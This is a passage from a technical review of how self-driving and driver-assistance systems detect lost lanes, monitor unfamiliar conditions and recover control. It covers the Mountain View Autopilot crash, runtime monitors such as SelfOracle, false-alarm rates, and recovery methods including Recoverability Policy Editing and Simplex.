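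*Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System* (Chaudhary, 2021) reports a Dutch road test of two production cars. The test conditions did not affect one car's lane detection, but the other car detected lanes much less reliably on wet roads and where the lines were dashed, and it could not detect lanes narrower than 3 m.

Yang and colleagues found similar differences in how often cars reported to the driver that they had lost the lane. The share of seconds with such a report rose from 14% on clear markings to 23% on faded ones for Hyundai, and from 5% to 9% for Honda, but fell from 31% to 21% for Toyota and Lexus. Wet roads had no clear effect, but the recordings contained too little wet driving to rule one out.

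A car may also continue to report a lane that it can barely detect. Yang and colleagues compared each car's display with openpilot's confidence and with strong steering by the driver. A statistical model then estimated how often each signal was right from the pattern of agreement among them, without using the true condition of the markings. The cars reported a lost lane in only an estimated 47% of the seconds when markings were hard to perceive (79% for Honda, 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai). The display never reported a loss in half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds.

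The 47% figure depends heavily on openpilot detecting lane lines correctly, because the model's estimate of poor markings closely follows openpilot's confidence. A car's own detector may sometimes have found lines that openpilot missed.

Yang and colleagues also looked at moments when openpilot's confidence was low, the display still showed a lane and the driver was barely steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when both systems detected the lane. But openpilot also supplied the position measurements, so some of that variation may come from its poor estimate of the lane. Even so, an empty lane output is too unreliable to be the only trigger for a fallback.

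### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X followed the wrong line on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver died. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car was in the second lane from the left, travelling at about 105 km/h and 25 m behind another vehicle, when it came to an exit on the left.

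A gore, a widening triangle of tarmac where nobody is meant to drive, separated the exit lane from the car's lane. It had a white line on each side. The right line, which was also the left edge of the car's lane, was worn and faded. The left line was easier to see. The gore was 5.3 m wide at the barrier. If it widened evenly, it was as wide as a 3.5 m lane about 65 m before the barrier.

The car's recorded data give the sequence:

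| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.9 s | Autopilot steers left, towards the gore, without an alert |
| 3.9 s | The car is fully inside the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate from about 100 km/h |
| 0 s | The car hits the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 114 km/h |

Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, identified a stronger line on the left of the gore, or both. NTSB investigators could not establish the exact reason. They found that the lines were visible and that the low sun caused only minor glare for a human driver.

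Autopilot normally steered using both the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. A dashcam showed the vehicle ahead continuing in the original lane while the Tesla moved into the gore, so checking the detected lane markings against that vehicle's path could in principle have exposed the error. Instead, when Autopilot lost the vehicle ahead, its speed control responded as if the road were open and accelerated towards the driver's chosen speed of about 120 km/h.

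The driver did not brake or steer, most likely because a game on his phone had distracted him. The car's data showed that it had made two similar movements to the left, apparently near the same place, in the previous four weeks. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected the car within two seconds. The NTSB named Autopilot's steering, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on the system as the probable cause. It also concluded that he would most likely have survived if the road authorities had repaired the crash cushion after an earlier collision.

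In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel. The alert appears if the system detects unusual lane lines, or if it finds no valid lane and no vehicle ahead. The NTSB does not know whether the alert would have prevented the crash. The second condition would not have applied when the car began to turn, because the system was still detecting the vehicle ahead.

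### A decision procedure

The trust times and the Mountain View crash both suggest acting before the software is certain that the lane has gone. One reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. **Slow down.** When confidence drops or two sources disagree about the lane, the car stops accelerating and begins to slow gently. It does not speed up just because the vehicle ahead has disappeared.
2. **Cross-check.** The software compares the last known lane with the map, road edges, barriers and the path of the vehicle ahead. It also checks the sensors to narrow down the cause.
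3. **Continue on a substitute, within a limit.** The car follows a substitute only if another independent source supports it. The limit depends on how fast the substitute's error could grow.
4. **Test the lane when it returns.** The software accepts a new line only if it persists for several frames and lies roughly where the old lane should have continued. Otherwise the car might jump to the edge of an exit.
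5. **Hand over or stop.** If no substitute is good enough, or the limit runs out, the car asks a person to drive or brings itself to a stop.

Michalke and colleagues built part of this procedure into a test car. A component called the lane monitor checks how long the software has tracked each line and how the line moves. It also compares the current scene with recordings in which the classical detector worked as intended, which is a simple form of out-of-distribution detection. If the lines are unstable and the scene is unlike those recordings, the system first combines the classical detector with the corridor network, then uses the network alone.

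The car also needs a path to follow while it stops. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², the example car needs 104 m to stop from 25 m/s. Even at 8 m/s², close to the limit on dry tarmac, it needs 39 m. On the 500 m bend, a car that steers straight ahead crosses the line after 29 m, so it would leave its lane before stopping at either braking rate.

When perception reports no lanes, the car can limit its speed so that it can stop within the part of its path that is still reliable. If that part has length d and the car brakes at a rate a, the maximum speed is √(2ad), ignoring the delay before the brakes act. With 50 m of reliable path and braking of 3 m/s², the limit is about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

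In a car with driver assistance, the person should already be watching the road, so the system can hand over control at once, but it has to alert the driver immediately. Before the Mountain View crash, when a driver's hands were off the wheel, Autopilot took 30 seconds to go from a visual warning, through two audible ones, to slowing the car to a stop. The example car travels 750 m in that time, though the schedule may suit a car that can still detect its lane. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that many drivers would get no alert about the lane.

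At Level 3, the person may need several seconds to take over. In five seconds, the example car covers 125 m, more than twice the distance over which a lane estimate with a one-degree error is reliable. Michalke and colleagues intend their corridor network partly to provide this extra time. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it always needs a reliable path long enough to stop in.

### Driving with lanes or without them

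The main advantage of lane-based software is that engineers can inspect its lane output and write rules for it. Michalke and colleagues argue that classical detectors are still a valid choice because they work well in normal conditions and engineers understand their weaknesses. On motorways, the software must also identify which lane every other vehicle is in, which it cannot do from free space alone.

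But those rules work only if the software detects that the lane is missing or wrong. Each substitute also adds another switchover that can happen too late or at the wrong moment.

A lane-free policy avoids that switch. It can respond to kerbs, parked cars, other traffic and faint paint together, without first reducing them to two lane lines. It also doesn't have to treat the lane centre as the best position. Wang and colleagues found that lane-keeping systems stayed centred as an oncoming vehicle approached, while a human driver moved away from it. They report that Tesla's newer software, Full Self-Driving, already adjusts its position for large vehicles and bends.

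The drawback of a lane-free policy is that it may have no lane output, so the rest of the software can't use a blank output as a signal to slow down.

An end-to-end policy could choose the path while separate software detects lanes and drivable area and slows the car if the path crosses a boundary without a reason. The separate software would need a different kind of sensor for at least some of its checks, because glare or dirt on a shared camera could cause errors in both systems at once.

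## How a car can notice that it is somewhere unfamiliar

A car cannot rely on its lane output going blank when it is somewhere unfamiliar, so it needs a runtime monitor. This component checks during driving whether the policy's inputs or outputs are reliable enough for the rest of the software to use. Most monitors compute a score several times a second and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

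### Why the policy's own confidence is a poor guide

The policy's own confidence would be the easiest score to compute. A network that chooses among several paths usually converts their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top path a probability of 67%, while scores of 10, 5 and 0 give it 99%. This calculation doesn't measure how close the image is to the training data, so an unfamiliar image can also produce high confidence.

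Many steering networks output a single angle with no measure of confidence. That angle is hard to check because the best angle for a new frame is generally unknown, as Stocco and Calzana (2019) point out in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They instead judge a policy by whether its steering leads to a collision or takes the car off the road.

A network can instead learn to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to take a whole path. That probability should be low for a path into a wall. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested this in the CARLA simulator by collecting 50 crashes for each planner and examining the score four seconds before each crash. A single network's probability gave no useful warning. In an unfamiliar place, the network has to extrapolate both its driving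 and its probabilities, and both can be wrong.

### Five kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Input | Score | One way to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Camera image | Difference between the image and a network's copy of it | The value that 5% of normal images exceed |
| Ensemble disagreement | Observations and the planned path | Variance of the path's log-probability across several networks | The value that misses a chosen share of known failures |
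| Feature distance | The driving network's internal features | How improbable the features are, given those from training | The value that best separates good frames from bad ones |
| Consistency over time | Recent plans and controls | How much they change between steps | The value that gives at most 5% false positives |
| Map or physics cross-check | The plan and a map, or expected and measured motion | Size of the disagreement | A fixed limit, such as two seconds' distance to other road users |

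Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it only on normal driving, so it should rebuild ordinary road views well and unfamiliar ones badly.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, each from a different random start and on a different sample of the recordings. Suppose three networks assign log-probabilities of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9 to a path, which gives a variance of 0.007. At an unfamiliar roundabout they might assign −2, −9 and −4, with a variance of 8.7. The networks can still agree on a bad path, because their samples all come from the same drives.

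*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measures feature distance by compressing a network's internal features to 128 numbers per frame and fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training frames. A new frame scores higher the farther it is from where the training frames cluster.

A consistency monitor compares successive plans. One plan might put the example car 0.2 m left of the lane centre one second later, and a plan made a tenth of a second after the first might put it 0.9 m to the right at that same moment, even though the road has probably not changed that much. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind as a baseline. A consistency monitor would probably miss the slow sideways drift that Yadav and colleagues described, because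 the plans would barely change from one step to the next.

Physics checks don't depend on what the road looks like. At 8 m/s with its front wheels turned 5 degrees, the example car should turn at about 14 degrees a second. If its gyroscope measures only 7, the front tyres are probably sliding, as they might on wet grass.

### SelfOracle

SelfOracle, Stocco and Calzana's monitor, uses an autoencoder and needs no access to the driving network. It takes the squared difference between each pixel and the autoencoder's copy of it, then averages over the image and over recent frames so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm. To choose the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In one example, where the curve has a mean of 0.038, a threshold of 0.056 would give false alarms on 5% of normal images, and a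 threshold of 0.065 on 1%.

The researchers tested the monitor in the Udacity driving simulator, using three steering networks on three tracks at up to 30 mph. Each network drove two laps of each track in the conditions it had learned from and two laps in each of seven other conditions that combined darkness, rain, snow and fog, for a total of 72 simulations. The researchers then ran the monitor on the recorded images in windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the track.

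| Target false-alarm rate | Crashes and exits predicted | False alarms, familiar conditions | False alarms, new conditions | Alarms in new conditions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

These results are for the best type of autoencoder, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate in familiar conditions was close to that, at 4.6% of three-second windows, which supports the gamma method. However, this is still about 55 false alarms an hour.

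According to the paper's abstract, predictions can come up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana warn that this result may be partly due to the tracks, where the weather and darkness were designed to worsen steadily. A sudden hazard, such as a patch of mud beyond a bend, would come without this gradual change.

SelfOracle did much worse in a recent retest. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) applied it in *Drive the Thoughts* to Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short explanation before each planned path. They trained two versions of the monitor on about 126,000 images. One flagged 3 of 9 unsafe plans and 16 of 91 safe ones, and the other flagged no unsafe plans and 3 safe ones. Of 15 more unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes, one version typically flagged 1 and the other 2. These samples are small, but the drop is plausible because a planner can choose an unsafe path even in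 a scene that looks ordinary. In the original test, bad weather both changed the images and caused the crashes.

### Robust imitative planning and the CARNOVEL scenes

Filos and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose the path as well as to raise an alarm. In their method, robust imitative planning, every network in the ensemble scores each candidate path. Suppose three networks give path A log-probabilities of −1, −9 and −2, and path B −4, −4 and −5. The cautious version of the method compares the paths' worst scores and picks B, because −5 is higher than −9. A milder version compares their averages and picks A.

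To test it, they built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA scenes unlike the town where the networks learned to drive. It includes seven turns at unusual angles, four hills, five roundabouts and eleven routes through busy streets. Each planner attempted every scene ten times, and the table gives the percentage of attempts in which it reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy streets |
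|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

The gains are clear on hills and roundabouts but less certain on the turns and busy streets, where the standard errors are as large as 14 and 23 points. Another planner completed none of the roundabouts, whose shape was unfamiliar to it. Poor perception cannot explain that failure, because the planner received the simulator's exact state instead of sensor data.

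Four seconds before a crash, the ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign, unlike the single network's probability. Because Filos and colleagues started with crashes and looked back at the signals before them, their comparison does not show how often either signal would raise a false alarm during safe driving. Even the best ensemble failed in most of the roundabouts, so the car would often need a fallback after an alarm.

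### Monitors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It is trained on far more than driving recordings, so engineers hope that it can recognise dangers missing from a driving policy's training data. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew each planned path on the front camera image and asked two such models whether it was safe. In CARLA scenarios, the models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the paths that would have led to a collision within 2.5 seconds.

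They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features and set its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past examples with known outcomes. In the basic version, engineers who want to miss at most 10% of unsafe paths rank 856 unsafe examples from the highest estimated danger to the lowest and set the threshold at the 772nd. Marques and colleagues also adjusted the threshold to each scene by giving more weight to similar past examples. The monitors now caught 89.6% and 88.4% of the unsafe paths but also raised alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe frames.

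Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee holds only if new drives are statistically similar to the calibration examples. That may not be true in an unfamiliar place. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been true even in their own tests, although the monitors still came close to the 90% target.

Yu and colleagues gave a language model map data and asked it whether Alpamayo's planned path matched Alpamayo's written explanation. Raw coordinates are misleading on a bend. One path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, although the explanation called for a small move to the left. But the lane curved right, and the path went from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it, which matched the explanation. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding these offsets from the lane centre raised the number of unsafe plans flagged from 5 to 7 of 9 and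 cut false alarms from 28 to 18 of 91. A simple check for other road users within two seconds' reach flagged 4 unsafe plans and 33 safe ones.

This test used only the 100 explanations, out of 150, that people had judged reliable. An unsafe path that matches its explanation can also pass the check, as two of the nine did.

Large monitors may not be necessary. In tests on robot manipulation, Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Progress Probes P²* that simple readouts of a policy's internal activations matched or beat monitors built on vision-language models, which also needed more computation. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of driving models that combine vision, language and action, found that current evaluations do not test whether the models can detect unfamiliar inputs while running.

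### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Suppose a monitor makes 10 checks a second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of them. In an hour it makes 36,000 checks and gives 36 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. To cut this to one an hour by moving the threshold, engineers would need a false-alarm rate below 0.003% per check. Research tests often allow much higher rates. Liang and colleagues compared monitors at up to 5% false positives per frame and 20 frames a second, which allows up to 3,600 false-positive frames in an hour of safe driving.

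Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if checks were independent. At 25 m/s the example car moves only 2.5 m between checks, so the shadow or wet patch that caused one false alarm is usually still in view at the next check. With independent checks, two false alarms in a row would start about once every 28 hours. The table compares independent checks with a case in which each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Both cases have a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, and an unbroken run counts as one alarm.

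| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour if independent | False alarms per hour if 90% continue | Minimum added delay | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3.6 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.036 | 3.2 | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 2.9 | 0.2 s | 5 m |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 s | 22.5 m |

When the checks are correlated, requiring three alarms removes only a fifth of the false alarms. Requiring ten removes about 60% but takes almost a second, and a car with a one-degree heading error reaches the lane line in about two seconds.

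The real delay can be longer because a danger may not set off every check. If it sets off 80% of them at random, the car waits an average of 1.25 checks for one alarm and 4.8 checks for three in a row. Averaging the score over recent frames, as SelfOracle does, similarly delays the alarm. A second monitor with a different kind of sensor can help more.

Warning times are already short. The best monitor in Liang and colleagues' main comparison gave an average warning of 0.70 seconds, counting missed failures as zero. It caught about half of the failures, so it warned of those about 1.4 seconds ahead on average. A rule requiring ten alarms in a row would use up nearly two thirds of that time.

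Predicting further ahead can give a car more time to react, but it can also cause more false alarms. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors that looked one or two steps ahead reacted too late. Monitors wrongly rejected 1% of normal driving when looking one step ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight.

False alarms also matter more when real dangers are rare. If a danger that the car's policy cannot handle comes up once every 100 hours, 2.9 false alarms an hour means 290 false alarms for each such danger. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control will pass between a driver and the car's automation, counts false alarms per hour of real driving. When allowed one false alarm per hour, the best models predicted 2% to 28% of handovers, depending on the task.

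A threshold can also become outdated as conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, reports false alarms on 8 to 9% of successful attempts in ordinary tests but on 19 to 37% when several conditions changed together. The monitor adjusted its threshold during use, but only after successful attempts. When the researchers let it adjust after failures too, it flagged 29% of failures instead of 94%, because the threshold had shifted to treat failures as normal.

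### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Some alarms counted as false correctly detect unfamiliar conditions. SelfOracle's autoencoder was trained only on normal conditions, so heavy snow was outside its training data. If the car drove through the snow without leaving the track, the test counted the alarm as false. Similarly, a road with fresh red tarmac may look unlike anything in the training recordings and still be safe.

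The opposite error, a low novelty score for a dangerous scene, is worse. Still water on a road can look like ordinary wet tarmac, so a flooded road may get a low score, and flooding has already led to a robotaxi recall. In fog, an autoencoder's reconstruction error might fall as the view gets worse, because a nearly uniform grey image is easy to rebuild.

Liang and colleagues therefore train their monitor to predict failures. It uses a driving network's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map to estimate whether a collision, traffic violation or departure from the route will follow within two seconds. On one driving network, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for the consistency baseline. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen frame before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. Both methods caught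 about half of the failures at the 5% false-positive limit.

Advani and colleagues directly compared novelty scores with failure prediction. They used VAD, an end-to-end planner, and LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. A VAD frame counted as a failure if the plan averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds, or led to a collision the human avoided. For LaneSegNet, failure meant an average error of more than 0.5 m in the mapped lanes.

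| Monitor | AUROC for VAD | AUROC for LaneSegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of internal features | 0.500–0.526 | 0.636–0.729 |
| Failure predictor using internal features | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| Failure predictor using outputs | 0.900 | 0.825 |

For VAD, the output-based predictor also used the car's motion and the navigation command. Novelty was almost useless for judging VAD's plans but fairly informative about lane mapping. Adding the networks' internal features to a monitor that already had their outputs did not measurably help. The output-based predictor scored 0.818 at detecting plans that would touch the road boundary when the human driver's path did not. Of these tests, this is the closest to predicting a road departure.

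Part of VAD's high score may come from recognising turns, where errors are more common. Advani and colleagues found that, on sharply curving paths alone, every monitor was close to chance at identifying errors in the final heading. The tests also used recorded drives rather than closed-loop driving.

### When a novelty score is still useful

These results favour failure predictors on roads similar to those in their training data. They are weaker evidence against novelty scores, because the test frames came from the same collections as the training frames and may have contained little that was new. A failure predictor is also a learned model, so on a road unlike any in its training data, a low risk estimate may be as unreliable as the policy's steering.

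Failure predictors also need examples of failure. Liang and colleagues could collect crashes in a simulator, but a company cannot do that on public roads, and a monitor trained on one policy's mistakes may miss those of its successor. SelfOracle needs only examples of normal driving and works with any camera-based policy. According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that this independence from the policy leaves it with no information about what happens inside the driving network.

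A car could use the two scores for different decisions. On familiar roads, it would use the failure predictor to decide whether a plan is acceptable. When the novelty score is high, the car would have less reason to trust a plan that the predictor rates acceptable, so it might slow down and check the plan against a map or another sensor. Novelty alone would rarely justify an emergency stop, because it is such weak evidence of danger.

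The main experiments here tested whether a monitor could predict trouble, not whether it could recognise a car already on the roadside verge. Stocco and Calzana's simulator put the car back in a safe position after each crash or exit, and they left the next 60 frames out of the evaluation. On grass, a physics check for wheel slip may be more useful than a camera-based score.

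## How a car can be steered back at run time

When a monitor raises an alarm, steering can sometimes still bring the car back, depending on the car's position, its sideways speed and the grip of its tyres.

### Feasible, recoverable and lost states

Suppose the example car is travelling at 25 m/s and drifting towards the edge of the road at 1.5 m/s, which means its heading is off by about 3.4 degrees. To stop the drift, the car has to accelerate sideways in the opposite direction. The sideways distance it needs is the square of its drift speed divided by twice that acceleration, which is about 0.4 m at 3 m/s² and 1.1 m at 1 m/s².

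If the car's normal policy steers gently and never uses more than 1 m/s², while the tyres and steering allow 3 m/s², the distance left to the edge determines what happens:

| Distance to the edge | Outcome | Type of state |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.1 m | The policy stops the drift in time | Feasible |
| 0.4 m to 1.1 m | The policy would leave the road, but sharper steering stops the drift | Recoverable |
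| Less than 0.4 m | The car leaves the road even with the sharpest steering | Lost |

A policy's feasible set contains every state from which the car stays safe forever under that policy. In a recoverable state, the car must first take a different action from the one the policy would choose, and the policy can then resume control.

The boundaries depend on the surface, how hard the car is braking, and how soon the correction starts. Tyres share their grip between braking and steering, so if wet grass allows 2.5 m/s² in total and the car is braking at 2.3 m/s², only about 1 m/s² is left for steering. If the correction starts 0.3 seconds late, the car drifts another 0.45 m. Even with 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, it then needs 0.83 m in total, almost all of the 0.85 m it has when centred in its lane.

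A car that cannot recover under one policy may still be safe under another. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, define recovery as a safe return to the feasible set of a particular policy, meaning the states that policy can handle. In their simulated motorway, which has an on-ramp and a construction zone, the policy steers towards the lane centre only when the car is already near it. From some positions on the ramp, the car cannot get back to this policy's feasible set, although a different policy could keep it safe where it is.

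### Recoverability Policy Editing

Guan and Li's method, Recoverability Policy Editing (RPE), leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a correction to its output in recoverable states.

Guan and Li's method begins by estimating the feasible set, the states from which the driving policy can keep the car safe. In principle, a computer could mark every state in which the car is currently safe, then repeatedly unmark each state from which the policy's next action leads to an unmarked one. After 100 passes, the states still marked are safe for at least 100 steps. A car has far too many states to list, so Guan and Li train a neural network on simulated drives instead. If a drive finishes without a collision or a departure from the drivable area, they label all its states 1. If it fails, they label every state up to the first failure 0. The network's output, F, estimates whether the policy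 can keep the car safe starting from a new state.

A second network estimates the recovery value, G. In theory, G is 1 inside the feasible set and 0 in states that are unsafe or from which the car cannot return safely. In all other states it is βⁿ, where β is slightly below 1 and n is the number of steps the car needs to return. With β = 0.99, a return in 10 steps gives 0.90, and a return in 100 steps gives 0.37. The best action is therefore the one that leads to the next state with the highest G.

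The edited policy combines these parts:

edited output = π(s) + g(s) × δ(s)

Here s is the state, π is the original policy, δ is a learned correction to its planned path, and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. Training alternates between estimating how quickly the car returns with the current correction and improving the correction with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm introduced earlier. In the motorway example, the estimated recoverable set grew outwards from the feasible set during training.

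The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps small fluctuations in F from repeatedly switching the correction on and off. The limit on G is loose, because a value of 0.1 corresponds to a return that takes 229 steps. It mainly excludes states from which the network predicts no return.

In one test scenario, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters from the side. The original policy slows down and collides. With RPE, the gate opens three times for a total of 2.1 seconds, and the car speeds up and passes with 0.53 m to spare. Without either of the first two corrections, it collides. This is an awkward example of safety because the car avoids the crash by accelerating towards a red light, and the method's safety labels cover collisions and road departures but not traffic lights. The other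 vehicle also followed a recorded path, so it could not react.

### A 48% reduction, or 43%

Guan and Li tested RPE on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving, and report a 48% reduction in safety incidents. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 scenarios, and RPE made 117 of those safe. But it caused failures in 13 scenarios that the original policy had completed safely, so the net reduction is about 43%. For comparison, they retrained the whole policy with conventional reinforcement learning on the same data.

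| | Original policy | RPE | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios | 244 | 127 | 133 |
| Unsafe, of the 1,464 originally safe scenarios | 0 | 13 | 593 |
| Total unsafe | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The retrained policy fixed nearly as many failures but tripled the total number of failures, because it lost much of its original ability. This is strong evidence for limiting changes to a small set of states, but weaker evidence about returning to the road, because the totals combine collisions with road departures.

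Based on the published percentages, the gate opened in about 202 scenarios in the originally unsafe group, and 85 of those still ended in failure. It never opened in the other 42. In the originally safe group, it opened unnecessarily in about 85 scenarios that the original policy would have completed safely, including the 13 that became unsafe.

### What the guarantee assumes

RPE is mathematically guaranteed to keep the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. This is partly true by definition, since a recoverable state is one from which a safe return exists. The more substantial result is that the training procedure, in its ideal form, finds every recoverable state and the fastest way back from each.

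The proof uses the exact sets, while the tested system uses two networks that approximate them. Guan and Li do not establish whether the 85 failures that the correction did not prevent were impossible to avoid or whether the networks were wrong. Their labels also cover only the simulated drive, so a car that is about to leave the road when the simulation ends still gets a label of 1.

The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. A real car can meet this condition only if its state includes everything that affects its motion. If the software doesn't represent the difference between tarmac and wet grass, the same steering command can have different results in what looks like the same state.

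Like other learned monitors, the feasibility network may be unreliable in unfamiliar places. It takes its input from the original model's internal features, so both could be wrong about a muddy verge at the same time.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, in this case a learned one, with a simple controller designed for dangerous situations and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

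The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the car on the road. Suppose the controller can accelerate the car sideways at up to 2 m/s² and the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. If the car is drifting sideways at 1.5 m/s, the controller needs 0.56 m to stop the drift, and the car may move another 0.15 m before the next check. The monitor should therefore switch when about 0.71 m remains. If its estimate of the road edge is wrong by 0.5 m, the real distance may be only 0.21 m, and the proof no longer applies.

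A Simplex architecture also needs a rule for switching back. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the high-performance controller resumes once the system is safe and stable. That is a weaker condition than RPE's. A car rolling slowly along a flat verge is stable, but a policy trained on marked lanes may be unable to drive on from there.

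The usual design requires engineers to prove in advance that the simple backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. They proved that the overall design is safe and demonstrated it with neural networks that keep groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding.

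A backup can also be entirely learned. In *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022) rewarded a second policy for behaving differently from the first. They tested this on a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the car can either speed up and pass in front of the other cars or slow down and go between them. The second policy gives the car another option if its sensors become less reliable, but there is no proof that this option is safe.

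Simplex remains attractive because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges, a realistic learned driving system still cannot be completely verified. Its main drawback is caution, since the monitor has to take over early and often if the simple controller can recover from only a few states.

### Changing one command at a time

A safety filter checks each command from the policy and changes it only as much as needed to keep the car safe. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), the filter predicts whether the steering and drivetrain commands would let the car stay within the track boundaries, and alters them if not.

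The calculation is an optimisation problem, which *Chronos and CRS* (2022) sets out for a miniature racing car. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of commands that meets three conditions:

- The first command is as close as possible to the one the policy requested.
- The car stays within its limits, such as the track boundaries, all the way through the sequence.
- The sequence ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe.

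The filter also penalises abrupt changes between commands. If the policy's own command can begin such a sequence, the filter barely alters it.

The condition on the final state matters because a car in the middle of the track can already be going too fast for the next turn. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses an oval with 20 m straights and turns of 12 m radius, on which the car must stay within 3 m of the centreline. If the tyres allow an acceleration of 8 m/s², the car can take these turns at no more than about 9.8 m/s. A car at 15 m/s must start braking about 8 m before the turn. A filter that only checked whether the car would still be on the track half a second later would act too late.

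These filters are better suited to keeping a car on the road than to bringing it back. Once the car is outside the track boundaries, the optimisation problem above has no solution, because the starting point already breaks the limits. Engineers could allow temporary violations and penalise them heavily, but they would then have to decide how the car should behave outside the limits, which the original problem did not require.

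### Steering towards familiar states

Another approach is to move the car towards states that are common in its training data. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues developed this approach for a robot arm trained by behaviour cloning (*Back to the Manifold*, 2022).

One recovery method for robots uses two networks. The first is trained to convert camera images into points in three-dimensional space, so that when the robot's gripper moves 5 cm to the left, its point moves by the same amount. The second estimates how densely the training examples cover each part of that space, using a mixture of bell curves. To recover, the robot moves its gripper in the direction in which this density rises fastest.

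The robot blends the recovery action with the action from its normal policy. If the software scores the current position's familiarity at 0.2 out of 1, the command is 20% normal action and 80% recovery action. The normal policy gradually takes over as the robot gets closer to familiar positions.

Recovery produced large gains in a task where the robot had to pick up a small container and drop it into a larger one. When Reichlin and colleagues pushed the gripper in a random direction at the start, recovery raised the completion rate from 10% to 70%. Without that initial push, it raised the rate from 25% to 55%. In another task, where the robot had to push the container across the table, the rate rose only from 20% to 25%.

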